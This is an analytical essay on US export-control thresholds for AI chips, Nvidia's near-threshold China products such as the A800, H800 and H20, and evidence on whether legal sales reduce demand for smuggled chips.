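# Legal near-threshold AI chips and the demand for smuggled ones

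## Export thresholds, the chips built to meet them, and how to test their effect on smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips used to build and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20. In January 2026 the US government also opened a licensing route for a much stronger Nvidia chip, the H200. Alongside this legal trade, a black market grew in which smugglers brought in the top-end chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to China, and dealers there resold them, generally without breaking Chinese law.

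A near-threshold chip is designed to perform just below the level at which US rules require an export licence for China. A smuggled chip is a controlled chip that someone physically brings into China in breach of US export law. The pressure-valve hypothesis is that legal near-threshold chips reduce demand for smuggled top-end chips, and that removing the legal chips increases that demand. If this is right, some buyers turn to smugglers each time the US government closes a loophole. The hypothesis also matters for proposals for a global ban, an international agreement that would prohibit advanced AI development everywhere and control the chips it needs, because such a ban might leave buyers with no legal alternative.

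### Why the line exists and why products gather under it

The US government justifies the controls mainly on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put more weight on large AI models, which officials feared could improve weapons design and cyberattacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* describes a broader aim, saying that US policy since 2022 has been to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI.

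A government that wants to stop some chips and let others through needs a test that exporters can apply to a product, and the Bureau chose numerical thresholds. Officials presume they will refuse a licence to export a chip just above the line to China, while a chip far enough below it needs no licence. A designer can therefore give up some performance on one measure and keep the whole Chinese market. The researcher Lennart Heim, speaking on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, called this "the typical game", in which officials draw lines and new chips appear right below them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* records a warning from Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that still enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

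### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 rule, which took effect for chips on 21 October that year, required a licence only for chips that reached both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on communication speed.

The arithmetic measure later acquired the name total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. AI chips can handle numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or sometimes fewer, and shorter numbers go faster at some cost in precision, so multiplying by the bit length puts the formats on one scale. The limit was 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The 2023 text gives the exact formula:

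TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) a chip performs per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts.

Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which chips exchange data, which matters most when many of them train one model together. The 2022 limit was 600 gigabytes per second for traffic in both directions combined. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" that speed, so a software lock that a customer could remove would not have exempted a chip.

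Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992, just over the 2022 limit, and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit. The rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia made a legal version, the A800, by slowing the interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second and leaving the TPP unchanged. The H800, a newer design, also had a slowed interconnect, which made it legal even though its TPP was more than three times the limit.

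The Bureau conceded the point in October 2023, writing that chips outside its first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule removed interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, as the National Law Review notes, and introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For chips that makers design or market for data centres, the 2023 limits work as follows:

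- An exporter needs a licence if TPP is 4,800 or more, or if TPP is 1,600 or more and performance density is 5.92 or more.
- An exporter must notify the Bureau and wait for a review of up to 25 days if TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92. The same applies if TPP is 1,600 or more and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

The density limit prevents buyers from getting round the limit on speed by linking up a larger number of small, efficient chips. Under it, a chip with a TPP just below 4,800 escapes the licence requirement only if its area exceeds about 811 square millimetres, nearly as large as the A100's 826. Chips that large are expensive to make. In an example from *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, 20 random defects spoil 20 of the 66 A100s on a wafer, but only 20 of 600 phone processors.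 Goujon and Kleinhans read the new rule as a message to chip designers not to bother building for the Chinese market, since the limits would eventually cover their chips too. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, but its restrictions on high-performance chips applied from 23 October.

Within weeks, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had samples ready of the H20, a chip it had designed to avoid the notification requirement as well as the licence requirement. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the notification band begins. If its area matches the H100's, which is 814 square millimetres by Goujon and Kleinhans's figures, its density is 2.9, just under the band's density threshold of 3.2.

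### What each chip can do

The table gives arithmetic speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, without the shortcut known as sparsity. The last column refers to US law only.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (16-bit, dense) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Interconnect bandwidth (gigabytes per second, both directions) | When sale to China was legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | Until 2022 |
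| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | Late 2022 to 23 October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | Never without a licence |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | About March to 23 October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | Early 2024 to April 2025; by licence from August 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | By licence from January 2026 |
| B200 | 2,250–2,500 | 8 | 1,800 | Never |

The 16-bit format is the fairest common basis because the A100 and A800 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic natively. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) describes this limitation for the A800. The A100 figures come from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, and the H200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, with its one-way interconnect figure of 450 doubled to match the others. The H800 row is based on *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese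 AI company DeepSeek, which trained models on the chip. The paper lists only two reductions from the H100, in the interconnect and in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI work hardly uses. CSIS gives the H800's interconnect as 300 gigabytes per second, but DeepSeek's figure of 400 is better because the company ran the hardware. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Its arithmetic figure is a range because Nvidia sells the chip in faster and slower configurations.

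Other published chip speeds may not be comparable with these because some assume sparsity. Some Nvidia chips can skip multiplications by zero, which doubles their advertised speed on models whose developers have set parameters to zero in a fixed pattern. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with an asterisk. Another version of the datasheet (Nvidia, 2024) states that this figure assumes sparsity and is half as high without it. Both export rules require the figure without sparsity, known as the dense figure. Comparing 1,979 with the H20's dense 148 makes the H100 look 13 times as fast, but the like-for-like ratio is 6.7. The H100's dense speed at 8 bits is also 1,979, so the same number appears in print with two meanings.

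Headlines can also understate the performance gap between a compliant chip and a restricted one. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* is based on an entry in a general-purpose benchmark, but the specifications in the same article put the H20's 16-bit arithmetic performance 85% below the H100's.

### Training and inference

How much the H20 falls short depends on whether it is used for training, which builds a model, or inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Processing speed typically limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Bandwidth matters for inference because a language model produces its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the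 chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has. Patel and colleagues calculated that one of the new China-only chips would run large language models more than 20% faster than the H100. The performance gap is how much worse the best legal chip is than the best smuggled one for a given kind of work. It was very large for training but could be negative for inference, so chips can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

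Specifications also overstate the gap where engineers can work around a weakness. DeepSeek compensated for the H800's slow interconnect by training without tensor parallelism, which splits individual calculations across chips and needs constant traffic between them. It also scheduled communication to overlap with computation, and fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network cards. Slow arithmetic is harder to work around. Buyers can compensate with more chips, which is why Khan and colleagues argue that performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip, but the extra chips need space, power and networking.

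### Substitutes or complements

In economic terms the pressure-valve hypothesis treats legal and smuggled chips as substitutes. A buyer who can get either will smuggle when the extra value of the better chip exceeds what it costs to get it illegally:

value of smuggled chip − value of legal chip > extra price + risk + lost support

Risk covers seizure, fraud and punishment. Lost support covers the warranty, repairs and technical help that come with a legal purchase. All of these terms differ between buyers, especially the value of the chips. Judged by arithmetic speed alone, a smuggled H100 is worth nearly seven H20s to a company that trains models. For inference limited by memory bandwidth, it is worth only about 0.84 of an H20, so a buyer would have no reason to pay a premium for it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the H20 kept inference buyers out of the black market but did little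 to deter training buyers. The A800 and H800, whose arithmetic speed was not reduced, should have deterred both groups more effectively.

If the government blocks sales of the legal chip, the buyer compares a smuggled chip with the next best option, which may be a Chinese-made chip, rented time on chips abroad, or going without. The worse that option is, the more buyers turn to smugglers. The number that matters for policy is the displacement rate, which is the amount of smuggled computing power that one unit of legally sold computing power replaces. Legal sales add nothing to China's total computing power if the rate is one, and add almost their full amount if it is near zero.

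Some analysts assume in their forecasts that legal chips would replace smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress assumes that China would have no need to smuggle if the United States allowed sales of the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with about half the power of the flagship at half the price. With only the older H200 on legal sale, it assumes that some smuggling of Blackwell chips would continue. Both assumptions follow from the reasoning above, but they are inputs to a model and so are not evidence that buyers behave this way.

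Legal chips could instead increase demand for smuggled ones if the two are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. Legal and smuggled Nvidia chips run the same software, so a Chinese company that hires engineers and writes code for its legal H20s has also prepared itself to use smuggled H100s. It might train a model on the smuggled chips and serve customers on the legal ones, in which case cheap legal inference makes the training run more worthwhile. If so, cutting off the H20 would weaken demand for smuggled chips. This reasoning rests on how the chips can be used together and does not establish the size of the effect. The chips could also be substitutes for some buyers and complements for others, in which case the market would show only the net effect.

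### The price-and-quantity test

Each time the United States allowed or blocked a near-threshold chip, it changed Chinese buyers' legal alternatives to smuggled chips. If legal chips return and both the quantity and the price of smuggled chips fall, demand for smuggled chips has fallen, as the pressure-valve hypothesis predicts. If both rise, demand has grown, which would fit legal and smuggled chips being complements. When a legal chip is blocked, each hypothesis predicts the opposite changes.

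A falling price for smuggled chips does not by itself show that demand fell, because the price also falls when smugglers get better at their work. If the price falls while the quantity rises, supply has grown, though demand may also have fallen by a smaller amount. A rising price with a falling quantity means that supply has shrunk, whatever happened to demand.

The black-market premium, the percentage by which a smuggled chip's price in China exceeds the ordinary price elsewhere, is a better indicator than the price in China alone. If a chip gets cheaper worldwide, its price in China will probably fall too, even if smuggling hasn't changed. Quantities are weaker evidence than prices because smuggled chips don't appear in customs declarations, so every figure is an estimate. The direction of a change in quantity is usually more reliable than its size.

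### What else moves the black market

A near-threshold chip stays the same while Nvidia's newer chips get faster. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three years, according to Khan and colleagues. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the H20 is 6.7 times slower than the H100 and 15 to 17 times slower than the newer B200. A legal chip can therefore become less attractive to buyers even if the rules don't change, and smuggling may grow while the chip is still on sale.

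The AI boom biases the test in a more predictable way. Demand for all kinds of AI chips has climbed for most of the period, so it tends to be higher after any change than before it. This growth pushes smuggling up after the government blocks a legal chip, which makes the pressure-valve hypothesis look better supported than it is. It also works against the fall in smuggling that the hypothesis predicts when the government allows a chip back. A drop in smuggling after legal sales resume is therefore stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a rise after they stop.

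Enforcement affects the supply of smuggled chips, and it has sometimes changed on the same day as the thresholds. The October 2023 rule took the A800 and H800 off the market and also extended licence requirements to dozens of other countries, partly to block diversion through them. The loss of legal chips should have raised demand for smuggled ones, while the wider licence requirements should have made them harder to supply. Both changes would raise the price of smuggled chips, but the first would increase the quantity sold and the second would reduce it. A higher price after October 2023 is therefore not enough to tell which change caused it.

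Smuggling networks also take time to form, because someone has to find suppliers, intermediaries and buyers who trust one another. Until then, new demand mostly raises prices. A rise in volume a year later may therefore come from demand that appeared at the start or from supply that has only just caught up. Stockpiles obscure the timing further, because a company that filled its warehouse before a deadline has no reason to smuggle for months afterwards. The Bureau defended the short notice it gave in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese users stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

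## October 2022 to October 2023: the A800 and H800

The officials who wrote the first rule assumed that Chinese companies' best legal substitute would be the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025). They thought Nvidia would need several years, the usual time for a new AI chip, to design one for China that exceeded one limit and stayed below the other. But Nvidia was selling such a chip, the A800, before the end of 2022.

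Nvidia did this by altering a chip it already made. Manufacturing always leaves some defects, so Nvidia builds spare parts into its designs, along with electrical fuses that it can blow to switch off a faulty part and save the rest of the chip. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow the interconnect without reducing their processing speed. The H800 needed a little re-engineering. Rhodium Group notes that Intel also released a cut-down AI chip within months of the rule.

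Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended. The government did not correct it until October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the best smuggled ones.

### What the slower interconnect cost a buyer

A chip that is waiting for data from other chips does no arithmetic, so the cost of a slow interconnect depends on how much of the time goes on waiting. Suppose that unrestricted chips spend a share *c* of their time waiting for transfers, and that each transfer takes *k* times as long on the restricted version. Then:

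speed relative to the unrestricted chip = 1 / (1 − c + c × k)

Based on the chips' interconnect speeds, *k* is 1.5 for the A800 (600/400) and 2.25 for the H800 (900/400). If the unrestricted chips spend 20% of their time waiting on the interconnect, the A800 runs at 91% of the A100's speed and the H800 at 80% of the H100's. A buyer who runs a small model on a single chip loses no speed.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, put the actual loss at 10 to 30%. The formula gives an H800 that loss when an H100 would spend 9% to 34% of its time waiting, which is a believable range for large training runs. DeepSeek reduced *c* by scheduling communication to overlap with computation.

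Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, gave a much higher figure, saying that US restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results. CSIS interprets this as the penalty for using the H800 instead of the H100. The H800's slower interconnect can't explain the upper end of that range, because even a program that only moved data over it would take just 2.25 times as long. Liang's figure probably includes other disadvantages.

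With the H800 losing 10 to 30% of the H100's training performance, a smuggled H100 was worth only 1.1 to 1.4 H800s to a company training a model, so the company had little reason to pay much extra for it. By the same measure, an H100 was worth nearly seven H20s.

### How many legal chips China bought

Nvidia warned in September 2022 that it could lose $400 million of sales in one quarter if Chinese customers refused its alternatives, but they bought them. According to CSIS, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023. That total includes chips that few people use for AI, and no precise figure exists for the A800 and H800 alone.

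The best guide to their share is the *Financial Times*'s report in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed orders worth $5 billion. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) calculated that the orders came to about 500,000 chips if all of them were A800s, and perhaps only 200,000 if the 2024 deliveries were H800s. The October 2023 rule took effect before those deliveries were due, so unless Nvidia shipped early, the companies never legally received most of their orders.

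Supply was short even while the chips were legal. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) cites market sources who said new orders for chips just under the thresholds would take more than half a year to arrive. The H800 was on the market for only about seven months, so a customer who ordered H800s in late spring might not have received them before the ban.

### DeepSeek and the H800

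The United States had already banned the H800 by the time it became clear how well the chip could meet demand for training. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a large language model that it had trained on 2,048 H800s, as Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe in the company's paper on its hardware. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running continuously. At $2 per chip-hour it would have cost $5.6 million. CSIS stresses that this figure excludes the hundreds of experiments before the run and the further training after it. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best that American companies had introduced in mid-2024.

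However, DeepSeek was an unusual customer. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose trading depended on getting the most speed out of its computers, and less experienced engineers might have lost more performance to the slow interconnect. Its cluster was also small by American standards. In July 2023 the start-up Inflection was already planning one with 22,000 H100s. V3 shows that a skilled company could train a strong model on H800s, but a company that wanted a cluster ten times larger might still have struggled to buy enough of them.

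Liang told an interviewer in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" for DeepSeek. The H800 had been off the market for nine months by then, so the remark is poor evidence that DeepSeek had been dissatisfied with that chip.

It was still disputed in March 2025 whether DeepSeek also had smuggled H100s. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, had reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, along with 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. Some Chinese media reports said that DeepSeek had used H100s to train R1, the model that followed V3. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide this, because disclosing it would have meant admitting to a breach of US law.

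The analyst Ben Thompson argued that DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800" (quoted in Willison 2025). With H100s, he wrote, the company would probably have used a larger cluster and put less effort into overcoming the lack of bandwidth. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also holds that the vast majority of the chips used for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were H800s and H20s.

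These positions can be reconciled. Thompson's argument is strong evidence about the chips DeepSeek used for V3, but it does not rule out H100s elsewhere in the company's data centres. SemiAnalysis' inventory includes H20s, which went on sale in 2024, so it describes DeepSeek's holdings after this period. CSIS's account of the inventory gives no date for the H100 purchases. If DeepSeek bought them in 2024, that would fit the pressure-valve hypothesis well, because the company would have used the legal chip while it could and turned to smugglers afterwards.

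### Smuggled chips in 2023

Estimates from the time put smuggling very low. Grunewald and Aird expected hundreds of controlled AI chips to reach China in 2023, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. Later the same month, CNAS also estimated hundreds but thought the low thousands plausible. Erich Grunewald co-wrote both papers, so the estimates are not independent, and both papers present them as guesses. A few hundred smuggled chips would equal less than 1% of the 100,000 A800s that four companies had ordered for that year, and 5,000 would equal 5%.

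The guess rested largely on press reports. *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Inquirer Business, 2023), a Reuters investigation from June 2023, draws on interviews with ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China. All said small numbers of A100s were easy to get, but only one could supply H100s. Vendors in Shenzhen asked $20,000 for an A100, double the usual price. *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban* (Lim, 2023), a July report for *The Straits Times*, lists one Shanghai seller's prices for both the banned A100 and the legal A800.

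| Chip | Where and when | Approximate price per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (legal) | Bulk orders by large companies, for 2023 delivery | $10,000 | Grunewald and Aird |
| A800 (legal) | Online seller, Shanghai, July 2023 | $15,000 | Lim |
| A100 (banned) | Online seller, Shanghai, July 2023 | $17,400 | Lim |
| A100 (banned) | Vendors quoting a Hong Kong start-up, June 2023 | $19,150 | Inquirer Business |
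| A100 (banned) | Vendors in Shenzhen, June 2023 | $20,000 | Inquirer Business |

The Shanghai seller quoted 125,000 yuan for the banned A100 and 108,000 yuan for the legal A800, a difference of only 16%. (The dollar figures above use the exchange rates in Lim's article.) The seller's A800 price was about 50% more than large companies were paying in bulk. So most of the black-market premium on the A100 seems to have come from a general shortage of AI chips in China, and only a small part from the ban or the A100's faster interconnect. These are one seller's asking prices, and nobody knows whether anyone paid them. But a 16% gap is about what one would expect if buyers saw the two chips as close substitutes.

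### Who bought them anyway

The Reuters vendors said their customers were mostly app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers, and one also mentioned Chinese local authorities. Pantheon Lab, a Hong Kong start-up, was looking for two to four A100s, and a department at the Chinese University of Hong Kong had bought four. Large companies such as Tencent and Alibaba were buying A800s and H800s.

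A buyer who needs four chips gains little from a faster interconnect. Such buyers probably chose A100s because a shop could supply them at once, while the legal chips went to companies that could order in bulk and wait. Vendors offered no warranty or support, and some warned that sellers were passing off refurbished chips as A100s. Shop staff in Shenzhen told *The Straits Times* that Chinese-made chips were a safer choice and that many customers found them good enough, though slower.

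Organisations on US blacklists had a different reason to smuggle. Exporters typically need a licence to supply any item covered by US export rules to an organisation on the main blacklist, the Entity List, so a chip that was legal for Tencent to buy could still be illegal for a weapons laboratory. Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (June 2023) cited reports that blacklisted organisations, including China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had obtained restricted chips through smuggling and by renting them over the cloud. Some had been evading controls for years. Grunewald and Aird cite a 2022 analysis which found that Chinese military units were already getting American AI chips that other buyers in China could import legally.

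This evidence suggests that most buyers of smuggled chips could not get the legal ones, because of either the queue or a blacklist. That supports the pressure-valve hypothesis, but large companies might also have avoided smuggled chips because vendors who sold a few at a time could not meet their needs. TrendForce, a research firm, estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s.

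### Did the H800 keep smuggling low?

CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told it that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. It also cites a report by the technology news site *The Information* that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were available, because they performed almost as well as the originals. Allen's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *DeepSeek*, gives the same timing but takes it from the CSIS paper, so it is not separate confirmation.

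The timing fits the hypothesis, but the prices fit it less well. Smuggled A100s probably would not have sold for double the usual price if legal chips had met all the demand. High prices and low quantities suggest that supply was scarce. Grunewald and Aird attributed most of the smuggling they saw to a shortage of legal chips, and guessed that there would have been almost none if Nvidia had supplied enough A800s and H800s. If they were right, a legal near-threshold chip reduces smuggling only to the extent that buyers can get it.

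Several other things could have kept smuggling low in 2023, including the stock of A100s that Chinese companies had imported before the ban. Estimates from May 2023 range from 40,000 to 200,000, and High-Flyer alone had more than 10,000 by mid-2022. Companies without their own could rent them. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) noted in July 2023 that Alibaba's cloud service offered A100s at competitive prices. The old stock also makes smuggling harder to measure, because some of the A100s on sale in Shenzhen may have entered China legally. But the stockpile can't have met all the demand, because four companies ordered $5 billion of new chips.

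The scarcity of H100s is harder to dismiss. Nvidia expected to ship around 550,000 in 2023, mostly to American companies, and demand exceeded supply everywhere. Smugglers would have had to compete for them with some of the world's richest companies. Output then grew, so H100 smuggling might have increased in 2024 even if the H800 had stayed legal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes the reasonable assumption that smuggling depended on output, and divides its estimate for 2024 between quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier.

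Smugglers may also have needed time to organise. CNAS thought that independent entrepreneurs were behind most of the trade in 2023, with little sign of sophisticated state-backed networks. But if large operations were running by early 2024, only months after the H800 ban, they did not take very long to build. Smugglers had already had a full year since the first rule, and demand for AI chips had been booming for much of it. That they expanded only after the legal chips disappeared is one of the better arguments for the pressure-valve hypothesis, although a network that became visible in early 2024 could have started forming well before October 2023.

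Large-scale smuggling may have gone unnoticed. Grunewald and Aird knew of no US enforcement effort specific to AI chips, and they gave only a 70% chance that the Bureau of Industry and Security would suspect smuggling of more than 25,000 chips a year within a year of it reaching that level. Most of the major press investigations came in 2024 or later. Grunewald and Fist warn that a lack of detailed data does not prove there was no smuggling.

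Later research has not settled the matter. Epoch AI's database of alleged cases covers only 2024 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips in trade records from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, but its summary does not divide them by year. DeepSeek's is the case where the date would matter most. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 10,000 H100s and even half of them arrived before October 2023, DeepSeek alone would have reached the top of Grunewald and Aird's range for the whole country.

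## October 2023 to April 2025: the H20 and the growth of smuggling

The October 2023 rule ended legal sales of the A800 and H800, and for about six months Chinese companies had little to replace them with. Nvidia had three slower chips ready for China, the strongest being the H20, but planned only small deliveries for early 2024. The South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* reports that the H20 became widely available in April 2024. It stayed on legal sale for a year. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, yet Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought in roughly 140,000 controlled chips that same year, compared with a guess of a few hundred for 2023.

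### Slow arithmetic, fast memory

The H20 has more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes instead of 80, and its memory is also faster. The H20's slow arithmetic matters more for jobs that need many operations for each byte fetched from memory. Every chip has a balance point, the number of operations per byte at which its arithmetic units and its memory are both fully busy. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, puts this point at about 590 for the H100 and 74 for the H20, for calculations with 8-bit numbers. A job that needs fewer operations per byte than a chip's balance point leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data.

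Generating text takes very few arithmetic operations per byte read from memory. In Liu's model of a large DeepSeek system, producing answers for 64 users at once takes about 11 operations per byte. An H20 running at 80% of its maximum memory bandwidth would then use only 12% of its arithmetic capacity. By the same calculation, an H100 would use 1.5%, so its extra arithmetic speed would be almost useless for this task.

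Inference also has an earlier step, in which the model processes the user's prompt. The chip handles many words of the prompt in parallel, so this step is usually limited by arithmetic speed, where the H20 is weak. The H20 is therefore better suited to writing long answers to short questions than to summarising long documents.

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* calls the H20 "a chip for deployment, not development" and argues that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. But in November 2024 the Chinese technology company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a strong language model that it said it had trained on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, take this as proof that better software can overcome limits on hardware. They also write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but that figure is far too high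 for arithmetic performance. Hunyuan-Large shows that a rich company could train a good model on H20s, but not that doing so was economical.

The distinction between training and inference was also becoming less clear. The Institute for Progress, which wanted the H20 banned, pointed out that inference had become central to training. Developers now have a model generate many trial answers, a task for which the H20 is well suited, and then train the model on the best ones.

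### A million chips at a discount

Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 at $12,000 to $15,000 a card, and a server with eight of them cost about 1.4 million yuan, the South China Morning Post reported. By May 2024 distributors were asking around 100,000 yuan ($13,800) a card and 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan a server. Some of these prices were more than 10% below that of the Ascend 910B, a competing chip from China's Huawei. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said the H20 cost more to make than the H100 because of its larger memory, but sold for half the price.

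Nvidia had cut the price because supply was plentiful and buyers had an alternative. In a non-exhaustive check of procurement records over six months, Reuters found only five state or state-linked organisations interested in buying H20s, against more than a dozen for the 910B. Private companies were keener, and Alibaba ordered more than 30,000 H20s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*. *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Chinese regulators advised AI companies in September 2024 to avoid the H20, so the Chinese government was also holding down legal demand.

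The figure of a million H20s is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Grunewald and Fist take it from Reuters, and Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* attributes it to analysts, who put the revenue at more than $12 billion. SemiAnalysis had forecast the same two numbers in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024), so the later figure may just repeat the forecast. Still, the two numbers imply about $12,000 a chip, which fits the known prices.

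H20 orders jumped in early 2025, when Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models and needed chips to run them. In March the server maker H3C warned of a shortage, though some of the demand came from companies stocking up before an expected ban. For much of 2024, a customer could get H20s in little over a month. The wait for legal chips was one of the main reasons to smuggle in 2023, but it can't explain most of the smuggling in 2024.

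### How Grunewald and Fist reached 140,000

Nobody counted the smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist built a model of the trade and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each unknown from a plausible range and records the total. They modelled two channels:

chips through small vendors = vendors × monthly sales per vendor × 12

chips through overseas cloud companies = companies × chips each orders × share diverted to China

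For the first channel, small vendors, they assumed 38 to 150 of them, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. For the second, they assumed one to ten companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the small vendors mattered, a 20% chance that both channels did, and a 5% chance that this account of smuggling was wrong. The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

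A rough calculation shows where the median comes from. The midpoints of the vendor ranges, using geometric means because the ranges are so wide, are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor. That gives about 117,000 chips a year, and the chance of a second channel raises the total.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the average vendor sold 130 chips a month. The news reports Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year, which they used as the bottom of their range. With 75 vendors, that comes to only 15,000 chips. They set the top of the range much higher because journalists had found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and some vendors with monthly orders in the hundreds. That is reasonable, but they concede that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders and that their method focuses on how smuggling could succeed rather than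 how it could fail. The reported cases support a figure in the tens of thousands fairly well. A figure above 100,000, which Grunewald and Fist think more likely than not, depends on large sellers that reporters have mostly not found.

The estimate is also far higher than their October 2023 forecast, in which they gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

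### Shares of China's new computing capacity

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China added in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40%, and 6% of the inference capacity it added, with a range of 1 to 30%.

The training share is higher because the two researchers assumed that an H100 achieves 40% of its theoretical speed in training and 12% in inference, while an H20 achieves 60% and 80%. With these figures, one H100 does the work of about 4.5 H20s in training but only one H20 in inference. If all 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s, they provided about 62% of the training capacity of the million H20s and 14% of their inference capacity.

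Huawei's Ascend 910C makes up the largest part of the total, ahead of both smuggled chips and H20s. Grunewald and Fist count 750,000 to 1.1 million of them. They derived this range from the number of pieces of silicon that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reportedly made for Huawei, so it covers chips that Huawei could assemble, not necessarily ones in use. If Huawei had assembled only a fraction of them by the end of 2024, smuggled chips made up a larger share of the total than they estimated.

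### Advertisements, orders and court cases

Part of the evidence comes from three Chinese online marketplaces, where Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings of each type gives 98,400, which is evidently where the paper got its figure of "around 100,000" H100s in stock in December 2024.

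That figure is very uncertain. Stock information was available for only some listings on one of the sites, some of the advertisements were probably fake, and several sellers may have been offering the same chips. But a company that wants thousands of chips is unlikely to buy them through a public listing. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a black market exists.

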